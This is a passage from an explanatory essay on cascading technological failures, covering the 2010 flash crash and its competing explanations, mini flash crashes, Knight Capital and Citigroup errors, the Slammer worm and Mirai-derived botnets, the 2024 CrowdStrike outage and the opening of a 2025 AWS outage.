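The paper gives the staff report little independent support, because the staff based part of their account on an early version of it and its authors had all worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors. It explains why intermediaries could not absorb the sale, but not why the fall became so steep around 2:41 or why prices could rise while the program sold its remaining 40,000 contracts. Something must have happened to the other buyers to produce both.

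### Where the buyers went

Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen studied the arbitrageurs, who make the dozen or so exchanges that trade the same American shares work as one market. When arbitrage stops, a large seller on one exchange can reach only the buyers there. *Prices Vibrate Before They Crash* (Menkveld, 2017) describes how prices for the same thing moved unusually far apart across exchanges seconds before they collapsed. This happened with the E-Mini and SPY, and with the 31 individual shares that crashed hardest. Yueshen wrote in INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash* that the shares whose prices diverged first were also the first to crash.

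At the widest point, people could buy the E-Mini for over 1% less than others were offering to pay for SPY, a very large gap for two products that track the same index. Waddell & Reed was selling the E-Mini, the cheaper of the two. The firm had been blamed for the crash, but it was also one of the main victims, with a loss that Yueshen estimated at between $98.6 million and $229.8 million.

This account fits the timing well, and it explains how the recovery could begin while the sale continued. It also complicates the idea that links between systems spread trouble, because the arbitrageurs had carried the selling into the share market, but the crash came when they stopped. In simulations of linked networks, too, some links spread overloads and others shared them. However, in *The Flash Crash*, their article in *Management Science*, Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence "suggestive". They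 don't establish why arbitrage failed, and a fast enough fall could itself make prices in the two markets diverge.

Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2010), in *The Microstructure of the ‘Flash Crash’*, offered a reason for market makers to leave. Order flow is "toxic" to a market maker when the people on the other side tend to know something it doesn't, so that it keeps buying just before prices fall. To estimate this, they divided trading into n buckets of equal volume V and measured how one-sided each was:

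VPIN = (sum of |buys − sells| over the n buckets) / (n × V)

VPIN stands for volume-synchronised probability of informed trading. It is 0 if buying and selling balance in every bucket and 1 if all the trading is in one direction. Easley and colleagues found that it rose in the hours and days before the crash, and suggested that market makers could use it to manage their risks and stay in the market.

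Andersen and Bondarenko, in *VPIN and the Flash Crash*, found that VPIN predicted short-term volatility poorly and reached its record after the crash, which makes it much less useful as a warning. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2014), in a rejoinder with the same main title, answered that their critics had attacked a method they did not advocate. Even if Easley and colleagues are right about VPIN, hours of rising toxicity may explain why the market was fragile but not why it gave way at that particular minute.

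### The trader in London

In April 2015 the American regulator alleged that Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded E-Minis from his parents' home in London, had also contributed to the conditions that led to the crash (CFTC, 2015). He used spoofing, which means placing orders that one intends to cancel, so that other traders see a false picture of supply and demand. Large sell orders just above the current price can make a market look as if it is about to fall.

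Sarao pleaded guilty to criminal charges in November 2016, as Fortune's *‘Flash Crash’ Trader Pleads Guilty to Fraud* (2016) reported. In a civil settlement, he also admitted that he had successfully manipulated the E-Mini on at least 12 days, including 6 May 2010, according to CFTC (2016). The criminal charges carried a maximum of 380 years in prison. He had already spent four months in a London jail, and was sentenced to one year of home detention because he had helped the government catch other cheats, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020).

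That settles whether he broke the law, but not whether he caused the crash. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in another paper called *The Flash Crash*, used data on every order in the market, timestamped to the millisecond, and found it "highly unlikely" that he could have caused the crash. Sell orders did pile up in the hour before it, in a way that fits his spoofing, but they were far from the current price. On the days they studied, orders that far away had almost no effect on later prices. They thought the nervous market and the way Waddell & Reed sold were enough to explain the fall.

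They could not rule Sarao out entirely, because some firms' programs may have been watching for distant orders, and nobody outside those firms knows what the programs did. The case is mixed evidence for Vinge's worry about gaming. One man with a home computer did manipulate one of the world's largest markets from another continent, repeatedly and for profit, but the evidence that he could break it is weak.

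Aldrich and colleagues also found a previously unreported fault. As the crash began, reports of SPY trades reached the public feed later and later, so traders saw stale prices. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the late reports began to carry a label marking them as delayed, and the recovery started immediately afterwards. The delays could have created a feedback loop with a lag, in which firms withdrew because they couldn't trust their data. They could also have been only a symptom of very heavy trading, and Aldrich and colleagues called their observations preliminary. The label appeared shortly after CME Group's five-second pause, so it is hard to tell how much the pause contributed to the recovery.

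The staff report's account still seems the best starting point, if the order is treated as a trigger and not a sufficient cause. The large, careless sale came when buyers had limited capacity and good reasons to leave the market. How much each reason contributed is still unclear, and nobody can rerun the afternoon without the sale.

### Thousands of tiny crashes

Whole-market crashes of this kind are rare, but very small ones may be common. In *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (*Scientific Reports*, 2013), the physicist Neil Johnson and colleagues counted the times a share's price moved at least ten times in a row in the same direction, by more than 0.8% in total, within a second and a half. They found 18,520 between January 2006 and February 2011, or about 14 per trading day across the market. The number rose steeply for durations below about a second, roughly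 the time a person needs to notice a danger and react. Johnson and colleagues took this as a sign that machines were interacting only with one another, too fast for people to intervene.

Anton Golub, John Keane and Ser-Huang Poon gave a more mundane explanation in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012). They blamed most of the events they studied on "intermarket sweep orders" and the splitting of trade across exchanges. American rules generally stop an exchange from filling an order at a worse price than another exchange is showing, but they protect only the best price on each exchange. A trader can use a sweep order to take those best prices everywhere and, at the same instant, work through the worse offers on one exchange. If few offers are waiting there, the price jumps, and then other traders fill the gap with new offers.

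Later work supports this. In *Impact and Recovery Process of Mini Flash Crashes* (2017), Tobias Braun and colleagues found that a single order accounted for the largest part of the price change in at least 60% of cases. A single order can use up the available offers and move the price without a cascade of machines reacting to one another. So Johnson's count is good evidence that prices can jump faster than people can react, but weak evidence that feedback between programs causes most of the jumps.

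Larger events are rarer, but several have happened since 2010. In April 2013, somebody hacked the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted a false report of explosions at the White House, and American share prices dropped and recovered within minutes. On 15 October 2014, the yield on ten-year US government bonds plunged and rebounded in about twelve minutes without any clear cause. The pound lost around 9% against the dollar early on 7 October 2016, mostly within minutes, and then regained much of it. The problem therefore affects government bonds and major currencies, which are among the world's most liquid markets, as well as obscure shares.

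Markets also fell suddenly before trading was automated, though. On 28 May 1962, when people still did the trading on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange, the Dow Jones index fell 5.7% without any obvious news. Automation has clearly made such falls faster.

### Knight Capital and Citigroup

Some failures begin inside one firm. Knight Capital was one of the largest traders of American shares when it installed new software on 1 August 2012. According to the SEC's October 2013 order against the firm, a technician had copied the new code to only seven of eight servers. The eighth still had an old function, unused since 2003, and the new software reused the setting that had once switched it on.

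The old function was meant to break a customer's order into small pieces and stop when they added up to the full amount. But in 2005 Knight had moved the code that kept count, without retesting the function. When the market opened, the eighth server had no feedback to make it stop, so it kept sending orders.

In about 45 minutes, Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. The system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before trading began, but they weren't designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. When staff tried to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, and those started to fail in the same way. Knight lost more than $460 million, and other investors had to rescue it within days. It merged with a competitor the following year.

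This was slow compared with the flash crash. Forty-five minutes is long enough for people to act, but the staff did not understand what they were seeing. That is much closer to Perrow's account of Three Mile Island than to a failure too fast for people to stop.

The best-documented sudden crash since 2022 also began with a mistake at one firm. On 2 May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London wanted to sell shares worth $58 million, but typed that figure into the field for the number of units, creating an order for $444 billion. According to the British regulators' notices of May 2024, Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion of this. The rest went to a program that splits large orders into small portions, which sold $1.4 billion of shares across Europe before the trader cancelled the order. The trader had been able to dismiss a pop-up with 711 warnings, though only the first 18 lines were visible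 without scrolling.

It was a public holiday in Britain, so there were fewer buyers than usual. Sweden's main share index fell by nearly 8% within minutes and then recovered most of the loss. The error cost Citigroup about $48 million, and British regulators fined it £61.6 million. Twelve years after Waddell & Reed's sale, an execution program could still sell far too much into a thin market, though this time other controls blocked most of the order.

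Cryptocurrency exchanges have a purer kind of cascade. Many of their customers trade with borrowed money, and if a customer's collateral loses too much value, the exchange's software sells it immediately. The sale lowers the price, which can trigger a forced sale of the next customer's collateral. On 10 and 11 October 2025, after President Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods, exchanges closed more than $19 billion of positions held with borrowed money in about a day, according to the data firm CoinGlass. The tariff threat started the fall in prices, but forced selling made it much worse.

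### Who bore the losses

The flash crash caused alarm, though little visible damage outside the markets. Accenture's shares briefly traded at one cent, and no factory closed as a result. Aldrich and colleagues point out that someone who saw only that day's opening and closing prices would not have noticed anything strange. Hundreds of billions of dollars of market value vanished and came back, but most shareholders did not trade in those minutes, so they lost nothing.

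The people who did trade could lose a great deal, while those on the other side of their trades gained. Small investors with stop-loss orders were especially exposed, since their shares could be sold at the lowest prices without their deciding anything further. Knight's shareholders lost most of their investment, but other firms took over its business and the wider market kept running.

Any lasting harm is harder to measure. Schapiro told the senators that the crash had undermined investors' faith in the markets, and if people trust markets less, companies may find it harder to raise money. A crash could do more harm if it came just before the close, when prices are used to value funds and set the collateral that lenders demand, or if it made a large bank insolvent. None of the cases here did that much harm. The 2008 crisis did enormous economic damage, but it did so over months because of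 bad loans and failing banks, not because programs traded too quickly.

Markets can also cancel trades after a failure, whereas most machinery has no way to undo damage such as a collision or a burnt-out transformer. After the flash crash, the exchanges cancelled the trades made at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. An investor who had sold at a loss of 59% got nothing back. Senator Jim Bunning called the cut-off arbitrary and the cancellations a bailout for sellers who had chosen to accept any price.

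## How quickly can household devices be turned into one weapon?

In a botnet, one operator controls a large set of hijacked devices, usually without the owners noticing, whereas the programs in the flash crash mostly did what their owners had told them to do. The operator may need hours or weeks to collect the devices, but can then aim them all at one target within seconds. Many of the devices are routers, cameras and television boxes, which contain the kind of embedded processor that Vinge wrote about.

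### Slammer's ten minutes

The Slammer worm, which Vinge later used as an example of fast malicious code, spread without an operator in one of the fastest outbreaks ever measured. It began to spread just before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003, through a flaw in Microsoft's SQL Server database software that the company had released a fix for months earlier. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) found in *Inside the Slammer Worm* that it infected more than 90% of the vulnerable machines within ten minutes. They recorded about 75,000 infected addresses in the first half hour and thought the true number was higher.

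Slammer infected computers running database software, but the same arithmetic applies to household devices. Each infected computer picked Internet addresses at random and sent a copy of the worm to each. The whole worm fitted into a single packet, the unit in which data cross the Internet, so the computer didn't have to wait for replies. The number of machines infected by Code Red, an earlier worm that did have to wait, doubled about every 37 minutes. Slammer's number doubled every 8.5 seconds, give or take a second, during the first minute, according to a preliminary report by Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*.

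If N0 machines are infected at the start and the number doubles every T seconds, the number after t seconds is

N(t) = N0 · 2^(t/T)

With one machine at the start and T = 8.5, this gives about 130 machines after one minute, 18,000 after two and 2.4 million after three.

The doubling time depends on how often a random guess succeeds. There are about 4.3 billion possible addresses, so with 75,000 vulnerable machines, roughly one guess in 57,000 would hit one. Early on, an infected machine made about 4,000 guesses a second on average, so it found a new victim about every 14 seconds. With continuous growth at that rate, the number of infected machines doubles about every 10 seconds (14 × ln 2), which is close to the measured figure.

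The 2.4 million is impossible, of course, because there weren't that many vulnerable machines. As a worm spreads, more and more of its guesses land on machines that already have it. If K machines are vulnerable, the number follows a logistic curve:

N(t) = K / (1 + (K/N0 − 1) · 2^(−t/T))

This is almost the same as simple doubling while N is far below K. With K = 75,000, the curve reaches half of the machines after about 2 minutes 18 seconds and 90% less than half a minute later, then flattens out.

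Slammer also ran short of network capacity. If all 75,000 machines had kept making 4,000 guesses a second, the total would have been 300 million a second. The rate peaked at about 55 million, around three minutes after the start, because copies of the worm were competing for the same connections and some networks had shut down under the load.

Slammer caused harm through its traffic, although it contained no instructions to damage anything. The traffic filled shared connections or crashed network equipment, mostly inside organisations with infected machines. Some of Bank of America's cash machines stopped working, as did data-entry terminals at the 911 emergency service in Bellevue, Washington, and airlines cancelled flights. Many sites began to block the worm's traffic within an hour, which relieved the congestion but did not limit the infection, because almost every vulnerable machine already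 had the worm. Slammer is stronger evidence than the flash crash that problems on a network can spread too fast for people to contain, since nobody could have stopped the worm by hand even if they had understood it immediately.

### Why 62 logins were enough

Thirteen years later, attackers built a larger force out of household devices, but it grew far more slowly. They used it for denial-of-service attacks, which send a website or network so much traffic that it can't respond to real users. Blocking any one device achieves very little when the traffic comes from many thousands.

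Mirai, the program that captured the devices, appeared on 1 August 2016. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) followed it for seven months, mainly by monitoring a block of 4.7 million Internet addresses with no computers behind them. Nobody had an ordinary reason to send anything to these addresses, but Mirai searched for victims at random, so some of its probes arrived there.

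The probes were easy to recognise because of a shortcut in Mirai's code, which always set a number in each probe to the destination address instead of a random value. The researchers saw 116.2 billion packets like this during the study, when they would have expected about 86 by chance.

These came from 55.4 million addresses, but that number is a poor measure of the botnet's size because Internet providers keep giving home devices new addresses. The researchers therefore counted how many devices were searching at the start of each hour. They also set up fake devices to catch copies of the program. Akamai, a network company that took part in the study, connected an imitation device to the botnets' control servers to record the operators' orders.

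Mirai got into devices by logging in. On each device it found, it tried ten combinations of username and password, picked at random from a list of 62. Many on the list were the factory settings of particular cameras, video recorders and routers. Manufacturers often gave every unit of a model the same password, a practice that some governments have since banned, and most owners had no reason to change the password. A security camera also has no obvious way to alert its owner that somebody else is using it. Restarting a device removed Mirai but did not change the password, so Mirai could get in again.

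A shared password is a common cause, like the one faulty component that disables a thousand devices together. Vinge hoped that varied software would prevent a complete failure. Antonakakis and colleagues linked the passwords used by Mirai and its later versions to 84 devices or manufacturers, but this variety gave little protection because so many manufacturers had made the same mistake. Mirai didn't destroy the devices, so this hardly refutes Vinge, but it shows that different products can have the same weakness even when they have no parts in common.

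Mirai infected about 11,000 devices in its first ten minutes and had 64,500 after 20 hours. Antonakakis and colleagues give an initial doubling time of 75 minutes, more than 500 times as long as Slammer's. That rate held for only part of the first day, since it would have taken the botnet from 11,000 to 64,500 devices in a little over three hours. The researchers suggest several reasons for the modest growth, including the devices' weak processors and connections. Mirai also guessed passwords inefficiently, trying only ten from a list of 62, so even if a device's password was on the list, Mirai had only about a one in six chance of trying it.

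The botnet then settled at 200,000 to 300,000 devices, peaked briefly at about 600,000 in late November and fell to around 100,000 by the end of February 2017. On 21 September 2016, it attacked the website of the security journalist Brian Krebs with 623 gigabits of data per second. The attack kept the site offline for nearly four days, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2025), Krebs's own publication.

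### The attack on Dyn

Mirai's source code became public at the end of September 2016, and rival operators soon had their own versions. One of these operators attacked Dyn, an American company, on 21 October.

Dyn ran name servers, which translate website names into the numerical addresses that computers use to find each other. Many companies pay a specialist like Dyn to do this. When Dyn's servers had too much traffic to respond, many people's browsers couldn't find Amazon, GitHub, Netflix, PayPal, Reddit or Twitter, although nobody needed to attack those sites' own computers.

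The sites had little in common except the supplier of their name servers. They became unreachable together because they all relied on that supplier, not because one site's failure brought down the next. A company that also used a second supplier's name servers could have stayed reachable.

Akamai's imitation device recorded 23 orders to attack Dyn between 11:07 and 16:55 UTC. Most of the attacks lasted about 25 seconds, but the last two orders were for attacks of one hour and five hours. About 71% of the 107,000 attacking addresses in Dyn's sample matched devices that were searching for other devices to infect the way Mirai did, so other machines may also have taken part.

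Antonakakis and colleagues think the attacker was probably after gaming companies rather than Dyn itself, and disrupted Dyn's other customers incidentally. They found that the addresses under attack were all linked to name servers for Sony's PlayStation network, and that the same botnet was attacking other gaming services between attacks on Dyn.

### Deutsche Telekom's routers

On November 26, a new version of Mirai appeared that used a flaw in a system that Internet providers use to manage customers' routers remotely. Routers failed, and over the following two days about 900,000 Deutsche Telekom customers in Germany, by the company's count, had trouble with their Internet, telephone or television service.

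Antonakakis and colleagues write that the flaw let the botnet spread through the routers, but Deutsche Telekom said at the time that the attempt to infect them had failed and had made them crash. If the company was right, Mirai did some of its most visible damage to devices it never captured, and the attacker gained nothing from crashing them, because a crashed router can't be used in an attack.

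Deutsche Telekom could also repair the routers through remote updates, and it quickly sent out a fix. Antonakakis and colleagues think this fix best explains the botnet's decline after its November peak. That explanation makes sense only if Mirai had captured many of the company's routers. However, devices at providers such as Eircom in Ireland and TalkTalk in Britain also joined the botnet in late November and had mostly dropped out by 10 December, so repairs elsewhere in Europe could account for some of the decline.

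### Thirty terabits per second

Criminals still use Mirai's leaked code. The developers of Aisuru, a botnet that the Chinese security company XLab first described in 2024, built their botnet from it. The Kimwolf botnet spread to devices that home networks usually shield from the outside, such as digital photo frames and web cameras. Some accounts treat the two as a single botnet, Aisuru-Kimwolf, which CyberInsider describes as made up mostly of infected Android TV devices.

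In May 2025, Aisuru attacked Krebs's site with 6.35 terabits (6,350 gigabits) per second, ten times the flow of the 2016 attack. On 6 October, somebody sent 29.6 terabits per second to a server for measuring such attacks, apparently as a test or a demonstration. In November, Cloudflare, an American company that protects websites, blocked an attack of 31.4 terabits per second, the record in its *2025 Q4 DDoS threat report*. The Hacker News (2026) reported that it lasted 35 seconds. Neither of Cloudflare's reports on 2026 so far mentions a larger attack.

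The record attack is about 50 times as large as the 2016 attack on Krebs's site, which works out to a doubling about every 20 months.

KrebsOnSecurity estimated that Aisuru had 300,000 devices, while Yoachimik and Pacheco (2025), in *Cloudflare's 2025 Q3 DDoS threat report*, estimated one to four million. To produce 29.6 terabits per second, 300,000 devices would each have to send about 100 megabits per second, which is more than many home connections can upload. One to four million devices would each need to send only 7 to 30 megabits per second, so the larger estimate seems more plausible. But the same people may have used several botnets on 6 October, and Cloudflare's *Aisuru botnet* (2025) includes among the infected machines rented computers in data centres, which can have much faster connections than a home camera.

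Mirai's 623-gigabit-per-second attack used perhaps 250,000 devices, each sending only about 2.5 megabits per second on average. So attacks have probably grown because of faster home connections as well as larger botnets.

### Damage on the way out

Aisuru's usual targets were online games, especially Minecraft, but its traffic also harmed the attacking devices' own networks. Dobbins (2025), in *ASERT Threat Summary*, reported that floods of more than 1.5 terabits per second leaving customers' homes had caused serious trouble for several broadband providers. Some attacks involved so many packets that components in large routers failed, disrupting traffic for people uninvolved in the attacks. Dobbins, who works for Netscout, a company that sells protection against such attacks, told KrebsOnSecurity that most providers had good defences against incoming attacks but many were far less prepared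 for attacks by their own customers' devices.

An engineer at a hosting company told KrebsOnSecurity that about 500 gigabits per second had come through Comcast's network alone, and expected this to slow other services. Comcast replied that its network was unaffected and could handle the traffic. The size of a flood is therefore only a rough guide to the harm, which also depends on where the traffic meets a bottleneck, as it did with Slammer.

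### Did the police make a difference?

In August 2025, the US Justice Department charged the alleged operator of Rapper Bot, one of Aisuru's competitors, and investigators seized Rapper Bot's control servers. The infected devices were still vulnerable, and the remaining botnets divided them up. Dobbins said even a restarted and cleaned device would generally be infected again within minutes of going back online.

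A larger operation followed on 19 March 2026, when American, Canadian and German authorities acted against Aisuru, Kimwolf and two other botnets, JackSkid and Mossad. Together, the four had captured more than three million devices, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026). Help Net Security's *Suspected KimWolf botnet admin arrested over DDoS-for-hire operation* attributes more than a million of these to Kimwolf. In May, Canadian police arrested a 23-year-old Ottawa man on suspicion of running Kimwolf, KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported. But CyberMaterial, a security newsletter, wrote that court records showed Kimwolf operating again after the March action.

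In its report on July to September 2026, Cloudflare (2026) noted that attacks above one terabit per second had fallen to 251 from 805 in the previous quarter, possibly because of the police action. The timing doesn't fit very well, because the number had risen about sixfold just after the March operation. Cloudflare's report on the first half of the year (Cloudflare, 2026) counted 935 such attacks, which leaves only 130 for January to March. The July to September figure was still nearly twice that.

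Some of the rise may not have come from household devices. Attackers can also send small forged requests to badly configured servers, which then send much larger replies to the victim. One type of this attack surged between April and June and almost disappeared in the next quarter. It is hard to tell what the police achieved, because Cloudflare doesn't break down the largest attacks by type and because a second operation in April, which involved 21 countries, targeted more than 75,000 customers of attack-for-hire services.

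### How much gets through

Between July and September 2026, Cloudflare blocked 18.2 million attacks that flood a network with packets, or more than 8,000 an hour. About 96% ended in under ten minutes, and 98% stayed below one gigabit per second. Its software blocks them without waiting for a person, since a 35-second attack ends before an analyst could look at the alert. By its own account, the company has 500 terabits per second of network capacity, so even the record attack would have used only about 6% of it.

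Judging by these numbers, a large automatic defence seems able to absorb nearly everything botnets now produce. But the numbers come from the company that sells the defence, and they cover only the attacks it blocked, not those that succeeded elsewhere. Cloudflare notes that an attack of 100 megabits per second, tiny by current standards, is enough to overwhelm a server or website. One specialist in protecting game servers told KrebsOnSecurity that withstanding Aisuru would cost at least $1 million a month in network capacity alone. The Justice Department said that Kimwolf's attacks cost some victims more than $1 million. A short attack can also leave services impaired for hours or days while operators repair the damage.

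Yoachimik and Pacheco warned that almost anyone could rent part of Aisuru for a few hundred to a few thousand dollars and "inflict chaos on entire nations". So far there is little sign of a botnet doing this. The closest candidate is Liberia, where Mirai's operators attacked the telephone company Lonestar Cell 616 times from October 2016 to February 2017. Reports disagreed about whether the attacks had badly damaged the whole country's Internet access. Antonakakis and colleagues could confirm the attacks but not their effect.

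### Is a botnet a cascade?

Slammer was clearly a cascade, because each infected machine directly infected well over one other machine on average until few vulnerable machines were left. Mirai spread in much the same way. Captured devices searched for new ones, although a separate program on the operator's side installed the malware.

In the attack itself, all the devices send traffic on one person's order, and no device sets off the next. This is closer to a common-cause failure, with the order as the shared input. Once the traffic is flowing, failures can spread again, for instance from Dyn to the sites that relied on it, or from a household's cameras to a router that also serves the neighbours.

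Botnet attacks are weak evidence for Vinge's fear that a network of devices would become unstable if left alone, because an attacker chooses the target and the moment. They are much better evidence for his remark about gaming such a world, since a small number of people learned what the devices would respond to, took control of millions of them remotely and rented them out.

But the attackers did not plan everything that followed. Slammer's author probably wasn't thinking about emergency terminals in Bellevue, and whoever attacked Dyn may have wanted only to annoy a gaming company. In both cases the damage spread through shared equipment or a shared supplier. Perrow would have recognised this kind of hidden connection, although he wrote about accidents rather than attacks.

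These botnets also made very little use of embedded processors' ability to act on the physical world, which was what worried Vinge most about them. The operators mostly wanted the devices' Internet connections, so the type of device mattered little. Researchers have worked out what might happen if attackers hijacked heaters and air conditioners and switched them all on together to disrupt a power grid. Such an attack would be much closer to the world Vinge described.

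## How can one faulty file or cloud service stop millions of computers?

A botnet's operator has to find a way into each device, but a software company's customers have already given it access, so an ordinary mistake in an update can reach all of them at once. On 19 July 2024, the American security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty file that crashed roughly a hundred times as many computers as the Slammer worm had infected. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates the number at about 8.5 million Windows computers.

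Cloud services create a similar dependence without installing software on their customers' machines. Two failures in late 2025, one caused by a missing address record and the other by an oversized file, made many sites and apps unusable even though they had no faults of their own.

### The 21st field

CrowdStrike's main product, Falcon, monitors a computer for signs of an attack. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls the memory, the disks and everything else on the machine. This part starts early each time the computer boots, so that it is running before most malicious programs can start. But if a program in the kernel tries to read an invalid memory address, Windows stops the whole computer, whereas it can close an ordinary program that makes the same mistake and carry on.

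CrowdStrike updates Falcon in two ways. New versions of the program go first to the company's own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else, and customers can choose to stay one or two versions behind. The company also sends out small data files, called channel files, with patterns of suspicious behaviour for Falcon to look for, so that it can respond quickly to new attacks without changing code. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the channel files did not go through the same gradual release, and customers had much less control over when they arrived.

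CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a feature added in February 2024 to detect attacks that abuse named pipes, which Windows programs use to exchange data. A definitions file listed 21 fields for each pattern, but the code on customers' computers supplied only 20 values to compare with them.

This did no damage for almost five months, because the 21st field always held a wildcard. A field normally sets a condition, such as text that has to appear. A wildcard matches anything, so Falcon never checked the missing value. CrowdStrike used a wildcard there in all its automated tests and in the four patterns it released in March and April.

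On 19 July, the company released two more patterns, and one of them had a real condition in the 21st field. A program called the Content Validator checked the new file before release but passed it, because its developers had also assumed there would be 21 values.

On customers' computers, Falcon stored the 20 values as a list of memory addresses. When it needed the 21st, it read whatever came straight after the end of the list, which programmers call an out-of-bounds read. Falcon checked whether this value was zero, which usually means an address is missing. The value passed that check but wasn't a valid address, and when Falcon tried to read from it, Windows crashed.

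CrowdStrike's several safeguards were much less independent than they looked. The tests all left the same field unexamined, and the validator contained the same wrong number as the definitions file. Like backups that a single cause can disable together, these safeguards failed together, in this case because they shared an assumption. A check of the list's length on the customer's computer would have prevented the crash, whatever had gone wrong earlier. CrowdStrike added one six days later.

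Falcon also contains machine-learning models, but they had nothing to do with the crash. CrowdStrike describes the channel files as "separate and distinct" from those models. Engineers wrote the patterns, and an ordinary counting mistake crashed the machines.

### 78 minutes

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27. Computers that were offline for those 78 minutes were unaffected, as were Macs and Linux machines. On average, about 109,000 of the affected computers received the file each minute. Slammer spread by trying random addresses, whereas CrowdStrike was already connected to every machine it wanted to reach.

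The correction could travel just as quickly, but many of the crashed machines couldn't receive it. On these machines Falcon started early in the boot, read the faulty file again and crashed the computer before it could connect to the Internet and download the correction. Some crashed machines did download the corrected file after a restart. For the rest, CrowdStrike's *Statement on Falcon Content Update for Windows Hosts* described a manual workaround, which was to start each computer in a restricted mode and delete the faulty file. If the disk was encrypted, this usually also required a recovery key, and a company might have stored its keys on a server that had crashed too.

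The repair therefore took far longer than the damage. If half of the affected machines each needed 15 minutes of somebody's time, which is only a guess, the work took about a million hours. CrowdStrike reported that about 99% of its Windows sensors were online by 29 July, ten days after the crash. The number of sensors online normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so the recovery was nearly complete by then.

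### Under one percent of Windows machines

Microsoft estimated that the update affected less than one percent of all Windows machines. The harm was disproportionately large because Falcon's customers are mostly organisations, including many that run critical services. An airline or a hospital could lose a large share of its computers in the same hour.

Most of the world's computers did not run Falcon and kept working, which partly supports Vinge's hope that varied software would prevent a complete failure. But variety across the world does little to protect an organisation that runs the same program on nearly all of its own machines.

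Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025) report the best measurements of the harm to hospitals in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*. They were already scanning American hospitals' Internet addresses to detect ransomware attacks, checking every few hours which addresses responded. They also checked the interfaces through which outside programs can request patient records. Immediately after the update, they found disruptions at 759 of 2,232 hospitals (34%).

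The record interfaces had an average of 6 outages a day in the two weeks before the crash and 128 on the day itself. Of the 1,098 disrupted services, Tully and colleagues classed 239 as directly concerning patients, including fetal monitoring, access to scans and staff access to patient records. More than half were either irrelevant to patient care or impossible to identify. About 58% of the outages that they timed by scanning addresses ended within six hours, but about 8% lasted more than two days.

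The evidence comes entirely from outside the hospitals, though. A system can stop responding to the Internet and still work for the doctors using it, and the scans would miss many systems behind a firewall. Address scans alone identified 460 of the 759 hospitals, and some of those may have had unrelated problems that day. The study covered only hospitals that used record software from one company, Epic. It also did not measure what happened to patients, so it cannot show how many people the outage hurt.

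### Why Delta took so long

Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights, by far the most of any American airline, and its disruption lasted well into the following week, according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*. Delta's chief executive, Ed Bastian, said the airline depended on Windows more than other airlines did (Fortune, 2024). CrowdStrike and Microsoft blamed outdated systems at Delta and said the airline had refused their help.

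Delta said at the time that one of its crew-tracking programs could not keep up with the number of changes after the shutdown. This helps explain why the trouble continued after most of the computers were working again. A cancelled flight leaves its crew and aircraft in the wrong city, so the next flight may have no crew. Each cancellation also gives the software more replacements to find.

The computer crashes were a common-cause failure, since the same faulty file crashed each machine independently. Delta then suffered a cascade, in which each cancelled flight made other cancellations more likely. Spare crews or a looser timetable might have shortened the cascade, but they would not have prevented any of the computer crashes. Other airlines received the same file and recovered sooner, so Delta's own systems probably contributed at least as much to the length of its disruption as CrowdStrike's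 mistake did.

Failures elsewhere also affected hospitals. Several of the largest American laboratory companies had delays or could not process results, so a hospital whose own computers had not crashed might still have had to wait for blood test results.

### Who paid

Parametrix, which models and insures against cloud outages, estimated within a week that the crash had caused $5.4 billion in direct losses for the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, excluding Microsoft. It expected insurance to cover only 10 to 20% of that. The estimate comes from a model, and Parametrix has an interest in selling insurance. The estimate also leaves out smaller firms, public services and nearly everyone outside the United States, so the worldwide cost could easily have been higher. Delta is suing CrowdStrike to recover losses that it puts at more than $500 million.

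CrowdStrike has paid much less so far. *Commitments and Contingencies*, part of its annual report of March 2026, lists about $178 million of expenses over two financial years, after insurance. That is about 3% of Parametrix's estimate, though it excludes the packages CrowdStrike offered customers to keep them.

The courts have done little to change this. According to CrowdStrike, a federal court dismissed a suit by airline passengers in June 2025, ruling that federal airline deregulation law overrides state-law claims about airline services. The passengers' appeal was still pending in March 2026. The same court dismissed the shareholders' case in January 2026, and they did not appeal.

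Delta's case has gone further. In May 2025, a judge in Georgia let Delta pursue much of its claim, including the argument that CrowdStrike was grossly negligent. According to Jonathan Stempel of Reuters, she pointed to Delta's allegation that testing the update on a single computer would have revealed the error. The root cause analysis makes this very plausible, because computers crashed as soon as Windows next reported activity on a named pipe. In March 2026 the two sides were still collecting evidence. The US government also investigated Delta's slow recovery and closed the inquiry in 2026, according to iTnews' *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown*.

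United Airlines has sued Homesite Insurance over a $5 million share of its CrowdStrike losses, although seven other insurers paid (Insurance Business, *United Airlines says Homesite alone refused to pay its CrowdStrike claim*, 2026). Homesite argues that other parties have already compensated United in full (Law360, *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*).

### An empty address record at Amazon

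Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computers, databases and other services from groups of data centres that it calls regions. On 19 October 2025, at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, a failure began in Northern Virginia, which InfoQ (2025) describes as AWS's most popular region. Most of it was over by 2:20 the next afternoon. The failure took down the messaging app Signal and other services for hours, according to Heise's *AWS Outage*.

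The trouble began with DynamoDB, a database that many customers and many of Amazon's own services use. Programs find it by name, as browsers found the websites that relied on Dyn, so they need a record that matches the name to the addresses of working machines. Amazon constantly adds and replaces these machines, so automatic processes kept the record up to date.

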